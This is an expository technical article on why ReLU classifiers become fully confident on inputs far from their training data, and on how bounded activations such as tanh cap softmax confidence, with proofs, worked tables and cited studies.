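# Bounded and saturating activation functions as a limit on neural network confidence far from the training data

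## Confidence, softmax and what counts as far from the data

An activation function in a neural network is bounded if its output stays within a fixed interval however large its input grows. It is saturating if it also levels off to a constant at each end, as the hyperbolic tangent does. Most modern classifiers, which assign a probability to each class in a fixed list, instead use an unbounded activation function, typically the rectified linear unit (ReLU). In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved that scaling up nearly any input far enough makes such a network almost certain of some class, even if the input resembles nothing in the training data. They argue that in a car or a hospital, a strange input should trigger a fallback, such as a second sensor or a human doctor, but a probability close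 to 1 gives no reason to use one. Whether a different activation function fixes this problem depends on what counts as a fix and how "far" is defined.

### From input to logits

A feedforward classifier passes its input $x$, a list of $d$ numbers, through a sequence of layers. Write $g^{(0)}(x) = x$. Each hidden layer $l = 1, \dots, L$ then computes

$$f^{(l)}(x) = W^{(l)} g^{(l-1)}(x) + b^{(l)}, \qquad g^{(l)}(x) = \sigma\big(f^{(l)}(x)\big).$$

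Training sets the weights $W^{(l)}$ and the biases $b^{(l)}$. Each entry of $f^{(l)}(x)$ is a pre-activation, a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs plus a bias. The activation function $\sigma$ is a fixed non-linear function that acts on each pre-activation separately. Without the non-linearity, extra layers would add nothing, because a stack of affine functions (weighted sums plus constants) is another affine function (Ye, 2026, *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning*).

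After the last hidden layer, which the literature calls the penultimate layer, the network takes one more weighted sum and applies no activation to it:

$$z(x) = W^{(L+1)} g^{(L)}(x) + b^{(L+1)}.$$

The result has $K$ entries, one per class. The entry $z_k$ is the logit of class $k$, a raw score that can be any real number. Logits are linear in the outputs of the penultimate layer, so if those outputs stay within a fixed interval, the logits are bounded for given weights.

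### Softmax and the logit gap

The softmax function turns logits into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{r=1}^{K} e^{z_r}}.$$

If three classes have logits 2, 1 and 0, the exponentials are 7.389, 2.718 and 1, which sum to 11.107, so the softmax probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The confidence of the prediction is the largest probability, 0.665. *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) uses the same definition, and treats equal probabilities of $1/K$ for $K$ classes as the ideal answer far from the data. Confidence cannot be below $1/K$, since $K$ numbers that sum to 1 cannot all be smaller than that.

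Now add 100 to all three logits. Every exponential grows by the same factor $e^{100}$, the factor cancels, and the probabilities stay exactly where they were. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax by $e^{z_k}$ makes this explicit:

$$p_k = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{r \neq k} e^{-(z_k - z_r)}}.$$

Softmax confidence depends only on the logit gaps, the differences $z_k - z_r$. Multiplying all the logits by a constant greater than 1 widens these gaps and raises confidence without changing the order of the classes. For example, logits of 4, 2 and 0 give a confidence of 0.867, while logits of 20, 10 and 0 give 0.99995. Large logits alone do not produce high confidence, since three logits of 1,000 give each class one third. Confidence approaches 1 only when the gaps between the leading class and every other class grow without limit, and it falls to $1/K$ for $K$ classes only when all the gaps shrink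 to zero. With two classes, a confidence of 99.9% requires a gap of $\ln 999$, or about 6.9.

### Families of activation function

Far from the data, the most important property of an activation function is its behaviour at large positive and large negative inputs. In the table, $t$ is the pre-activation and $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

| Activation | Formula | As $t \to -\infty$ | As $t \to +\infty$ |
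|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | $\max(0, t)$ | 0 | grows without bound |
| Softplus | $\ln(1 + e^t)$ | tends to 0 | grows without bound |
| GELU | $t\,\Phi(t)$ | tends to 0 | grows without bound |
| Swish | $t/(1 + e^{-t})$ | tends to 0 | grows without bound |
| Sigmoid | $1/(1 + e^{-t})$ | tends to 0 | tends to 1 |
| Tanh | $(e^t - e^{-t})/(e^t + e^{-t})$ | tends to −1 | tends to 1 |
| Clipped ReLU | $\min(c, \max(0, t))$ | 0 | $c$ |
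| Sine | $\sin(\omega t)$ | oscillates | oscillates |
| Gaussian | $e^{-t^2}$ | tends to 0 | tends to 0 |
| Tent | $\max(0, 1 - \lvert t \rvert)$ | 0 | 0 |
| Finite polynomial | for example $t^3$ | unbounded | unbounded |

Softplus, GELU and Swish, whose formulas here follow *Minimum width for universal approximation using squashable activation functions* (2025), are smooth relatives of ReLU that round off its corner at zero. For large positive $t$ they are practically equal to $t$, so the rounding makes little difference far from the data. Ye lists GELU as common in transformers, the design behind large language models, and SwiGLU as one of the most popular choices in recent models. If anything, current practice has moved further from boundedness, because SwiGLU multiplies a Swish by a second affine function of the input, so its output can grow with the square of the input.

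Sigmoid and tanh were the standard choices of the 1990s, according to *Deep Learning Activation Functions* (Hammad, 2024), a survey that describes saturation as the state in which the output hardly responds to changes in the input. A saturated unit passes almost no gradient back to earlier layers, and deep networks then train badly. The flat ends that limit confidence therefore also made these functions unpopular. Saturating functions flatten at different speeds. Softsign, $t/(1 + \lvert t \rvert)$, one of the 17 activations that *Deep Network Approximation* (2023) defines, has reached only 0.91 at $t = 10$, where tanh is within a hundred-millionth of its limit of 1.

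Sine is bounded but never levels off. *UncertaINR* (2022) tests it for reconstructing medical scans, with a frequency factor like the $\omega$ in the table. The review *Machine Learning* (2025) calls sinusoidal activations surprisingly effective in neural scene representation, where a network stores a scene as a function of position. Polynomial activations are rarer, but *Is it Time to Swish?* (2019) included the cube among 21 activations it compared on language tasks. Every non-constant polynomial is unbounded, and those of degree two or higher grow faster than ReLU.

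Gaussian and tent functions are local, meaning they respond to a band of pre-activations and return to zero on both sides. ReLU units can imitate this. In a proof about approximation, Ye combines three ReLUs into a tent on the interval from 0 to 1, as $2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(t) - 4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(t - \tfrac12) + 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(t - 1)$. A tent activation is zero outside its band by definition, but the ReLU version is zero to the right of 1 only because the slopes 2, −4 and 2 cancel exactly. Any small error in the weights leaves a slope that continues forever.

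Putting a bounded function somewhere in a network does not always limit the network's confidence far from the training data. Many deep networks use residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output: $x_{l+1} = x_l + h(x_l)$. Even if $h$ ends in a tanh, $x_l$ bypasses it, so the sum is still unbounded if $x_l$ is.

### Far away is not the same as unfamiliar

Theorems about distant inputs usually fix an input $x$ and multiply it by a factor $\alpha$ that grows without bound, so the points $\alpha x$ trace a ray from the origin. Along this ray, a first-layer unit with weights $w$ and bias $b$ has pre-activation $\alpha\, w^\top x + b$, whose magnitude grows linearly with $\alpha$ unless $w^\top x = 0$. The far-away limit is the value the network's output approaches as $\alpha$ increases.

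For tanh and sigmoid networks, that limit exists. In *Why Can't Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?*, Dakhmouche and Gorji (2025) proved that such a network with a single input converges exponentially fast to a constant as the input goes to positive infinity, and to a constant as it goes to negative infinity. Position along a ray depends on a single number, $\alpha$, so the result applies to each logit along each ray. In a tanh network, the first-layer units go to 1 or −1 according to the sign of $w^\top x$, and every later layer then settles on fixed values. Excluding directions where $w^\top x = 0$ for some unit, there are finitely many sign patterns and therefore finitely many limiting outputs, but nothing so far guarantees that any of them has low confidence. According to *Exactness at Inference* (2026), the outermost regions of the input space generally extend indefinitely because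 no data lie beyond them, and the network continues there as either an affine function or a saturated constant. A sine network keeps oscillating and in general has no limit far from the data.

Image pixel values usually lie between 0 and 1 after rescaling, so images cannot be scaled up indefinitely. Hein and colleagues say that their theorem does not apply directly within that range. To test how much scaling is needed, they started from images of random noise and searched for the smallest scaling factor $\alpha$ at which a trained ReLU network reached 99.9% confidence. Over 10,000 trials, the median was 8.1 for a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes such as airplanes and trucks. It was only 1.5 for handwritten digits, so modest scaling can be enough. Most of the scaled inputs were no longer valid images.

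A photograph of a house number has pixel values in the ordinary range, but a CIFAR-10 network has no correct class for it. Hein and colleagues found that their ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network had a mean confidence of 0.800 on such photographs, taken from the SVHN dataset, against 0.949 on CIFAR-10's own test images. This result doesn't involve a limit in which inputs move arbitrarily far from the data, because a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, and two valid images of that size can be at most about 55 units apart when pixels are scaled from 0 to 1.

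Inputs from a source other than the training data are usually called out-of-distribution. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark for detecting them, formally defines one distribution as out-of-distribution relative to another if regions that hold nearly all of its probability hold arbitrarily little of the other's. This definition does not involve distance, and the benchmark sorts its test sets into "near" and "far" by image content or by how difficult they are to detect. House numbers therefore count as "far" from CIFAR-10 even though they are not numerically far from it. Some authors use the term more narrowly. *COOkeD* (2025) reserves it for semantic shift, where new classes appear, and treats covariate shift, such as a known class under odd lighting or in a new style, as in-distribution.

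An input that is close to the training data in pixels may still be unfamiliar to the network. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) notes that a sample can differ little from the others in raw pixels but greatly in the representation a network has learned.

### Three claims about confidence

The claim that a network is not overconfident away from its data can mean at least three things, some of which would be more useful to a user than others.

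The weakest limit on confidence is that, for some $\delta > 0$, no input gets a confidence above $1 - \delta$. A ten-class network whose confidence never exceeds 0.98 satisfies this. A network's confidence ceiling is the highest confidence it can reach with its weights fixed.

A stronger claim is that confidence falls to chance level, about $1/K$ for $K$ classes, as an input moves farther out along a ray. Far enough out, a ten-class network would then give every class a probability close to 0.1.

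Most users want confidence to be lower on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones, wherever the unfamiliar ones lie. A CIFAR-10 network should be less confident about house numbers than about new photographs of trucks. Researchers often score this with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen familiar input gets higher confidence than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect separation). *Worst-Case Distance-Aware Error Bounds for Neural Networks* (2025) describes a related but more demanding ideal, in which uncertainty rises steadily with distance from the training data.

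Showing that confidence stays below 1 far from the data does not show that it falls to chance level. Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser (2025), in *Calibrated and uncertain?*, trained several kinds of classifier on artificial data with two input features and two classes. Most of the data lay within a radius of about 30, and the test points went out to 1,000. Far from the data, most of the ReLU networks gave one class a probability of about 1. The tanh networks gave around 0.8, still well above the chance level of 0.5. A Gaussian process, a statistical method that reverts to its starting assumptions where it has no data, gave about 0.5. This is a toy problem, and some of the tanh figures average over 20 networks whose individual answers may have been more extreme, but it shows that a limit below 1 can still be well above chance. Kristiadi and colleagues recall a similar theoretical result for two-class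 Bayesian ReLU networks, which average over many plausible settings of the weights. Far from the data, the confidence of these networks tends to a constant strictly less than 1, which need not be close to 0.5.

Chance-level confidence far from the data does not guarantee that confidence separates familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. A network that ignores its input and always answers $1/K$ has a confidence ceiling and is at chance level everywhere, but its confidence carries no information about which inputs are familiar. A network could also be nearly uniform far enough out along every ray and still give an image of a house number a confidence of 0.8, because that image is not far enough out. Conversely, a network can separate familiar from unfamiliar inputs fairly well without a useful ceiling. The ordinary CIFAR-10 network of Hein and colleagues, a ReLU network, separated its own test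 images from house numbers with an AUROC of 0.850, where chance is 0.5.

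## Why ReLU networks become fully confident far away

Hein and colleagues proved that a ReLU network becomes fully confident far from its training data. The proof relies on the geometry of the network and on the softmax. It makes no assumption about how well the network was trained, so a classifier with excellent test accuracy behaves this way too.

### The theorem

A ReLU network divides its input space into finitely many regions, and on each region $Q$ its logits are an affine function of the input:

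$$z(x) = Vx + a.$$

The matrix $V$ has one row per class, and $v_k$ denotes the row of class $k$. Both $V$ and $a$ differ from region to region. Suppose that no region has a matrix with two identical rows. Then for almost every input $x$ there is a class $k$ with

$$\lim_{\alpha \to \infty} p_k(\alpha x) = 1.$$

"Almost every" means that the exceptions together have zero volume. The theorem covers fully connected, convolutional and residual layers, average and max pooling, and leaky ReLU, a variant with a small slope for negative pre-activations. All of these keep the network piecewise affine.

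**The network is piecewise affine.** For a given input, each ReLU unit is either on, and passes its pre-activation through unchanged, or off, and outputs zero. Let $\Sigma^{(l)}$ be the diagonal matrix with a 1 for every unit of layer $l$ that is on and a 0 for every unit that is off. For two hidden layers,

$$z(x) = W^{(3)}\Sigma^{(2)}\big(W^{(2)}\Sigma^{(1)}(W^{(1)}x + b^{(1)}) + b^{(2)}\big) + b^{(3)}.$$

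Multiplying out gives $V = W^{(3)}\Sigma^{(2)}W^{(2)}\Sigma^{(1)}W^{(1)}$, and the remaining terms form $a$. As long as no unit switches on or off, $V$ and $a$ stay the same. A network with $N$ hidden units has at most $2^N$ on/off patterns, so the number of regions is finite. Each region is an intersection of $N$ half-spaces, one per unit, so it is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it.

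As $\alpha$ grows, every ray $\alpha x$ eventually stays in one region. Each region is convex, so it contains the segment between any two of its points, and a ray that leaves a region cannot re-enter it. Since there are finitely many regions, the ray can change regions only finitely many times. Beyond some scale, then, $V$ and $a$ no longer change.

**The logit gaps grow linearly.** In this last region the gap between classes $k$ and $r$ is

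$$z_k(\alpha x) - z_r(\alpha x) = \alpha\,(v_k - v_r)^\top x + a_k - a_r.$$

Let $k$ be the class with the largest $v_k^\top x$. If the rows differ, two classes can tie for the largest value only when $x$ lies on one of finitely many hyperplanes, which have zero volume. For all other $x$, the gap between $k$ and every other class grows without limit, and

$$p_k(\alpha x) = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{r \neq k} e^{-\alpha (v_k - v_r)^\top x \,-\, (a_k - a_r)}} \to 1.$$

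The shortfall from 1 shrinks exponentially in $\alpha$, which helps explain why modest scaling was enough in the experiments on noise images.

As $\alpha$ grows, the probability at $\alpha x$ approaches 1 for the class that the network would predict at $x$ if all its biases were zero. This is because dividing the logits at $\alpha x$ by $\alpha$ gives the output of the same network at $x$ with every bias divided by $\alpha$, and these biases shrink to zero as $\alpha$ grows. With its actual biases, the network may predict a different class at $x$.

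### A two-class example

Consider a network with two inputs and two hidden units,

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1 + 3),$$

and logits $z_1 = 0.1\,h_1$ and $z_2 = 0.2\,h_2$. Start from $x = (2, 1)$. At scale $\alpha$ the hidden units output $\alpha$ and $\max(0, 3 - \alpha)$, so the second unit switches off at $\alpha = 3$ and the ray enters its last region. There, the rows of $V$ are $(0.1, -0.1)$ and $(0, 0)$, and the gap $z_1 - z_2$ equals $0.1\alpha$. The last column of the table divides both logits by 10 before the softmax.

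| Scale $\alpha$ | $z_1$ | $z_2$ | Leading class | Confidence | Confidence, logits divided by 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 2 | 0.574 | 0.507 |
| 10 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.731 | 0.525 |
| 100 | 10 | 0 | 1 | 0.99995 | 0.731 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0 | 1 | 1 to 43 decimal places | 0.99995 |

The network slightly favours class 2 at first, but increasing only the size of the input makes it fully confident in class 1.

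### Why a fixed temperature does not help

Dividing the logits by a constant $T$, the temperature, is a standard way to reduce a classifier's overconfidence. Practitioners usually choose $T$ on held-out data that resemble the training data. The softmax depends only on the gaps between logits, and the temperature divides every gap by $T$. A gap that grows linearly in $\alpha$ therefore still grows linearly, with a smaller slope, and the confidence still tends to 1. In the example, a temperature of 10 means the input must be ten times larger to reach the same confidence.

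To hold confidence down along the whole ray, the temperature would have to grow at least in proportion to $\alpha$, so choosing it would require knowing how far away the input is. Hein and colleagues point out that a reject option, which lets a classifier decline to answer when its confidence is low, doesn't catch these inputs either, because the classifier's confidence on them is high.

### When two rows are equal

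Hein and colleagues call the condition on the rows very weak. They find it hard to imagine a normally trained network violating it unless its output is constant anyway. A violation in one region exempts only the inputs in that region. It seems impossible to them that rows would coincide in every unbounded region by accident, and they know of no training method that would cause this.

If the condition fails, the result depends on which rows coincide. If only losing classes share a row, confidence still tends to 1. If the two leading classes share a row, the gap between their logits stays at $a_k - a_r$ while the probabilities of all other classes tend to zero, so confidence tends to $1/(1 + e^{-\lvert a_k - a_r \rvert})$, which is between 0.5 and 1. If all rows are equal, every gap is constant and the prediction stops changing. The simplest case is when every unit in the penultimate layer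 switches off, so that $V$ is zero and the logits equal the output layer's biases. The confidence then depends on those biases and need not be low.

### Smooth activations

The conclusion doesn't depend on the regions used in the proof, which exist only for piecewise affine activations. In *Neural Networks Fail to Learn Periodic Functions and How to Fix It*, Ziyin, Hartwig and Ueda (2020) proved by induction over layers that a ReLU network tends to an affine function of $\alpha$ along any ray. They note that their proof uses only the activation's behaviour at large inputs, so it also applies to any continuous activation that approaches ReLU there, such as Swish.

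GELU meets the same requirement. Along a ray, a first-layer unit's pre-activation is $\alpha s + c$, with slope $s$. If $s$ is positive, a GELU or Swish unit outputs $\alpha s + c$ plus an error that tends to zero as $\alpha$ grows. If $s$ is negative, the output tends to zero, and if $s$ is zero, the output is constant. The next layer's inputs are therefore also affine in $\alpha$ up to a vanishing error, and the same reasoning applies there. The logits have the same slopes as in a ReLU network with the same weights. Smoothing ReLU's corner changes the constants, but when the slopes differ, the same class has the largest logit far enough along the ray.

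The output of a GELU network can grow on both sides, even though a single GELU unit grows on only one. *Exactness at Inference* tests this with networks that have one input and one output, trained to reproduce $x^2$ between −3 and 3. In a network of 64 GELU units, 34 had positive input weights and 30 had negative ones, so some units grew in each direction. The output rose linearly on both sides, to about 1,100 at $x = 200$ and 1,180 at $x = -200$. Of 15 networks with widths from 4 to 128, 14 grew on both sides. In the other, all the input weights were positive after training, so every unit's output approached zero for large negative inputs and the network's output returned to its bias. This is a one-input example of a penultimate layer switching off. These networks predict numbers rather than classes, but a classifier computes its logits in the same way.

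### Scaling only some of the inputs

Scaling all of an input's features together is artificial for many kinds of data. In a medical record, one measurement may be extreme while the rest are ordinary. Hoffmann and Klein (2026), in *Bayesian meta-learning for modeling Alzheimer's disease progression*, extended the theorem to this case. They argue that if only some features grow, the others contribute a constant to each first-layer pre-activation, and this constant can be added to the bias. This leaves a ReLU network whose inputs all grow, so the original theorem applies.

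Hoffmann and Klein use a model that predicts a patient's disease stage from a brain scan and a date. The scan's features stay in their usual range, but time has no upper limit. A patient with scans from 2005 to 2008 might want a prediction for 2025, and a ReLU network could then put nearly all its probability on one stage simply because the date is late. They report that on synthetic and real data, predictions already become this confident a few years beyond the observed history.

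Here the rows of $V$ have to differ in the columns for the inputs that grow, which is a stricter condition that they do not make explicit when they state the result. If two leading classes have the same coefficient for time and differ only in their coefficients for the scan, the gap between them stays constant as time passes.

### Other uncertainty measures and groups of networks

Perhaps the largest softmax probability is simply a poor measure of uncertainty, and a better one would register distance. Ulmer and Cinà (2020), in *Know Your Limits*, examined this for single networks and for groups of networks. A group may be an ensemble, meaning several networks trained separately, or a set of random variants of one network, as in Monte Carlo dropout, which switches off random units at prediction time. Besides confidence, they considered three measures:

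- Class variance measures how much the networks' probabilities for a class differ, averaged over classes.
- Predictive entropy is the entropy of the averaged probabilities, and is highest when these are uniform.
- Mutual information is the predictive entropy minus the average entropy of the individual networks. It is high when each network is sure of its answer but the answers conflict.

They scaled a single feature and assumed that, in the last region each network reaches, its matrix $V$ has no zero entries, so every logit goes to plus or minus infinity. From this, they proved that all four measures converge to fixed values. If the entries in the scaled feature's column also differ from one another, a single network becomes certain of one class, as in the original theorem. The no-zero assumption is stronger than necessary for convergence along a ray, because each logit gap in the last region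 either grows steadily or stays constant, and the probabilities converge in both cases.

An ensemble's averaged prediction can stop changing with distance and still be uncertain. Suppose that ten networks are trained on a two-class problem and that, far from the training data, each is fully confident, with seven predicting class A and three predicting class B. The averaged confidence is then 0.7. The predictive entropy and the mutual information are both 0.611, close to the maximum of 0.693, and the class variance is 0.21. If all ten agree, the confidence is 1 and the other three measures are 0. In both cases, the values stay the same farther out.

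Ulmer and Cinà conclude that such methods cannot reliably detect out-of-distribution inputs. Their theorem supports only the narrower claim that the uncertainty measures become constant, and a constant but high value would still be a useful warning. Whether the value is high depends on how much the networks disagree, which Ulmer and Cinà leave as an open question. On an artificial dataset of two interlocking half-moons, they found large open-ended areas of constant uncertainty for a single network, for dropout and for an ordinary ensemble. These areas were less apparent for an ensemble whose training encouraged its members to differ.

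Averaging over a continuous range of weights has a similar effect. *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (2020) attributes the far-away overconfidence mainly to using a single setting of the weights and ignoring uncertainty about them. With a Gaussian distribution over the weights, the average logit gap of a two-class network still grows linearly in $\alpha$, but so does its standard deviation. Their ratio therefore levels off, which explains why Kristiadi and colleagues find a limit below 1 on the network's confidence.

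### Following confidence outward from real images

Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, checked the prediction on several image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, including some trained to give low confidence on unfamiliar images. They started from images $x$ in CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 other classes, and moved away along paths $x + \alpha n$, where each entry of the direction $n$ was random noise between −0.5 and 0.5. Starting from an image instead of the origin changes only the constants in the logit gaps, so the theorem's reasoning still applies.

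They averaged confidence over 100 such paths. All models except GOOD and ProoD became maximally confident far away, even those that had given the original CIFAR-100 images low confidence.

GOOD is an earlier model by the same three researchers. It is trained to lower a computed upper bound on the confidence that any slightly altered version of an unfamiliar image can receive. In all the distant regions that Meinke and colleagues examined, every pre-activation in GOOD's penultimate layer was negative, so the last hidden units all output zero, the logits were constant, and confidence stayed low. The condition on the rows therefore does fail in practice, though in a network with unusual training and lower accuracy. The GOOD models classified about 87% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, compared with 95% for an ordinary network. There is also no guarantee that GOOD's confidence will stay low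 in directions that haven't been tested.

ProoD, the model that the paper introduces, does come with a guarantee. It adds a second ReLU network that estimates the probability $q(x)$ that an input is familiar, and mixes the classifier's answer with a uniform one:

$$p_k(x) = q(x)\, p_k^{\text{classifier}}(x) + \frac{1 - q(x)}{K}.$$

The second network's output weights are all negative, and ReLU outputs cannot be negative. If any unit in its last hidden layer grows without bound along a ray, the network's score therefore falls to minus infinity, $q$ tends to 0 and every class gets probability $1/K$. The growth that makes an ordinary network fully confident far from the data thus lowers the combined model's confidence. The guarantee does not hold in directions where none of these units grows. Meinke and colleagues used optimisation to search for such directions, and $q$ fell to 0 along all 100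 directions the search returned.

### Inputs with a limited range

The theorem does not apply directly to valid images because their pixel values are limited, but networks can still be overconfident on them. Hein and colleagues moved the pixel values of their scaled-up noise images back into the valid range, which made the images valid, though strange, inputs. Their ordinary CIFAR-10 network was more than 95% confident on 99.9% of them.

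Networks can respond differently to less contrived images. *Exactness at Inference* describes work by Kang and colleagues, who compared eight kinds of shift away from the training data. As inputs became less familiar, predictions tended to drift towards a constant close to the best prediction one could make without seeing the input. Such a constant is far from certainty about one class, though it does not necessarily give every class equal probability.

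For images, Hein and colleagues propose training the network to give uniform predictions on noise images and on versions of them altered to raise its confidence. This cut the 99.9% on CIFAR-10 to 3.4%, and raised the median scale factor needed for 99.9% confidence from 8.1 to 45.3. The network is still piecewise affine, so the limit does not change. They concluded that only a different architecture could change it, and proved that an existing one, the radial basis function network, gives nearly uniform predictions far from its training data.

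## What a bounded activation guarantees: a ceiling on confidence

Putting a bounded activation function in the penultimate layer is a smaller change than switching to a radial basis function network, and it bounds the logits, which is enough to keep confidence below a limit that is less than 1. However, that limit is often too close to 1 to make a difference.

### The ceiling formula

Suppose that the output $h_j$ of every penultimate unit stays between $-B$ and $B$. Write $W_{kj}$ for the weight from unit $j$ to class $k$, and $b_k$ for the output bias of class $k$. The gap between classes $k$ and $l$ is

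$$z_k - z_l = \sum_j (W_{kj} - W_{lj})\,h_j + b_k - b_l.$$

Each term of the sum is largest when $h_j$ has size $B$ and the same sign as the weight difference. Therefore

$$z_k - z_l \;\le\; B\sum_j \lvert W_{kj} - W_{lj}\rvert + b_k - b_l.$$

Let $D$ be the largest value of the right-hand side over all ordered pairs of classes. No gap exceeds $D$ on any input, so each of the $K-1$ exponentials in the denominator of the softmax is at least $e^{-D}$, and

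$$\text{confidence} \;\le\; \frac{1}{1 + (K-1)\,e^{-D}}.$$

For any finite $D$ this is less than 1. The bound covers every input, near or far, and makes no assumption about training.

For an activation that ranges from 0 to $c$, such as the sigmoid or a clipped ReLU, a unit with a negative weight difference can only reduce the gap. The gap is therefore at most $c\sum_j \max(0, W_{kj} - W_{lj}) + b_k - b_l$, where only positive weight differences add to the sum. Clipping the penultimate outputs of a ReLU network after training gives the same bound.

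The true confidence ceiling may be lower than the formula's value. There may be no input that drives every unit to its most favourable output at once. With three or more classes, the leading class may also be unable to reach a gap of $D$ over all its rivals at the same time.

Solving the formula for $D$ gives the largest gap that is compatible with a chosen ceiling $p$, namely $D = \ln\frac{(K-1)\,p}{1-p}$.

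| Ceiling $p$ | $D$ for 2 classes | $D$ for 10 classes | $D$ for 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 2.20 | 6.91 |
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 4.39 | 9.10 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 6.79 | 11.50 |
| 0.999 | 6.91 | 9.10 | 13.81 |

In a network of ordinary width, the ceiling can be too close to 1 to be useful. With 512 tanh units, ten classes, equal output biases, and an average absolute difference of 0.1 between the output weights of any two classes, $D = 512 \times 0.1 = 51.2$. The formula then gives a ceiling of about $1 - 5 \times 10^{-22}$, which standard 64-bit arithmetic rounds to exactly 1. To guarantee a ceiling of 0.9 through the formula, the average difference would have to be at most 0.0086. The guarantee's practical value therefore depends on how large the output weights become during training.

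### Only one layer has to be bounded

The derivation does not depend on the layers before the penultimate one, so they can use ReLU, convolutions or residual connections, and their outputs can grow without bound.

The bounded layer can also come earlier in the network. In *Activation Bottleneck*, Toller, Geiger and Hussain (2024) proved that a network's output is bounded if any hidden layer has bounded outputs and all later layers are Lipschitz continuous, meaning that a layer's output changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in its input. Continuity alone is enough, because the bounded outputs fit inside a closed box and a continuous function on a closed box is bounded. This weaker condition covers SwiGLU, which is continuous but not Lipschitz because it can grow quadratically. An earlier bottleneck gives a looser limit, since every later layer can stretch the range again.

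Toller and colleagues regard the bound as a defect because they want networks to forecast sequences with a trend. They trained small networks on the part of a straight line between −10 and 10 and tested them from −20 to 20. Networks with tanh or sigmoid units, including two standard recurrent designs, fit the line poorly, while versions with linear activations in the relevant places fit it easily. They prefer to fix this with a skip connection that carries values around the bounded layer.

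In a classifier, the same repair brings back the overconfidence. Suppose the logits also receive the input directly through a matrix $U$ with one row $u_k$ per class:

$$z(x) = W h(x) + Ux + b.$$

At $\alpha x$, the gap between the logits of classes $k$ and $l$ is $\alpha\,(u_k - u_l)^\top x$ plus a bounded term. Unless rows tie for the largest $u_k^\top x$, the first term eventually dominates as $\alpha$ grows, and confidence tends to 1, as in a ReLU network. For example, if the bounded term never exceeds 4.39 in size and $(u_k - u_l)^\top x$ is only 0.01, the gap is still at least 15.6 at $\alpha = 2{,}000$. To limit confidence, a residual network therefore needs to apply its bounded function to the whole sum after the last addition.

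Explanation methods can also need this kind of bound. *OPTIMUS-Prime* (2026) describes a search for a minimal set of units in an image classifier whose values alone guarantee the predicted class, whatever values between 0 and 1 the other units take. At the penultimate layer, this is another worst-case calculation for a linear function over a box. A sigmoid there would keep the values inside the box, but according to *OPTIMUS-Prime* this may be impractical, since modern activations such as ReLU have no upper limit. As an alternative, it suggests sampling the outputs, which gives a weaker, statistical guarantee.

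### The far-away limit of a tanh network

The ceiling limits how confident a bounded network can be but leaves open what it predicts far from the data. For tanh networks of any depth, Ziyin and colleagues proved that for every direction $u$ there is a constant vector $v_u$ with

$$\lim_{\alpha \to \infty} f(\alpha u) = v_u.$$

The proof uses the saturation of the first layer. Because tanh is continuous, every later layer then converges too. The proof doesn't address first-layer units whose weights $w_j$ satisfy $w_j^\top u = 0$, but the conclusion still holds because such a unit, with bias $c_j$, outputs $\tanh(c_j)$ at every $\alpha$.

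A network with ReLU layers below a tanh penultimate layer behaves similarly. The tanh units' pre-activations become affine in $\alpha$ once $\alpha$ is large enough, so each unit either saturates or stays constant. Saturation pushes the penultimate outputs towards a corner of the box. The largest possible gap also occurs at a corner, though not necessarily the same one.

A network with a bounded activation can level off at an implausible value. Ziyin and colleagues fitted networks with two hidden layers to 25 measurements of one person's body temperature, all between 35.5 and 37.5 °C. Twenty days beyond the data, the tanh and ReLU networks both predicted more than 39 °C.

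### One fixed prediction per cone

With a single hidden layer, the far-away limit has an explicit form. If no $w_j^\top u$ is zero,

$$z_k(\alpha u) \;\to\; \sum_j W_{kj}\,\operatorname{sgn}(w_j^\top u) + b_k.$$

The first-layer biases and the size of $w_j^\top u$ have dropped out, leaving only its sign. Each equation $w_j^\top u = 0$ defines a hyperplane through the origin, and these hyperplanes cut the input space into cones. All directions inside one cone share the same signs, so they lead to the same logits and class probabilities.

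An example network has two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, two hidden units, $h_1 = \tanh(x_1)$ and $h_2 = \tanh(x_2)$, and a logit gap of $z_1 - z_2 = 2h_1 + h_2 + \beta$, where $\beta$ is the difference between the output biases. The cones are the four quadrants of the input plane.

| Quadrant | Gap, $\beta = 0$ | Prediction | Gap, $\beta = 1$ | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1 > 0,\ x_2 > 0$ | 3 | class 1, 0.953 | 4 | class 1, 0.982 |
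| $x_1 > 0,\ x_2 < 0$ | 1 | class 1, 0.731 | 2 | class 1, 0.881 |
| $x_1 < 0,\ x_2 > 0$ | −1 | class 2, 0.731 | 0 | tie, 0.5 |
| $x_1 < 0,\ x_2 < 0$ | −3 | class 2, 0.953 | −2 | class 2, 0.881 |

When $\beta = 1$, confidence in one quadrant ends at chance level, but only because the numbers cancel. A slightly different output weight would move it away from chance.

In both columns, the gaps in opposite quadrants add up to $2\beta$. This holds for any tanh network with one hidden layer, because reversing the direction flips the sign of every hidden unit's output but doesn't change the output biases. If the output biases are equal, a network that gives class 1 a high probability far out in one direction must give class 2 the same probability far out in the opposite direction.

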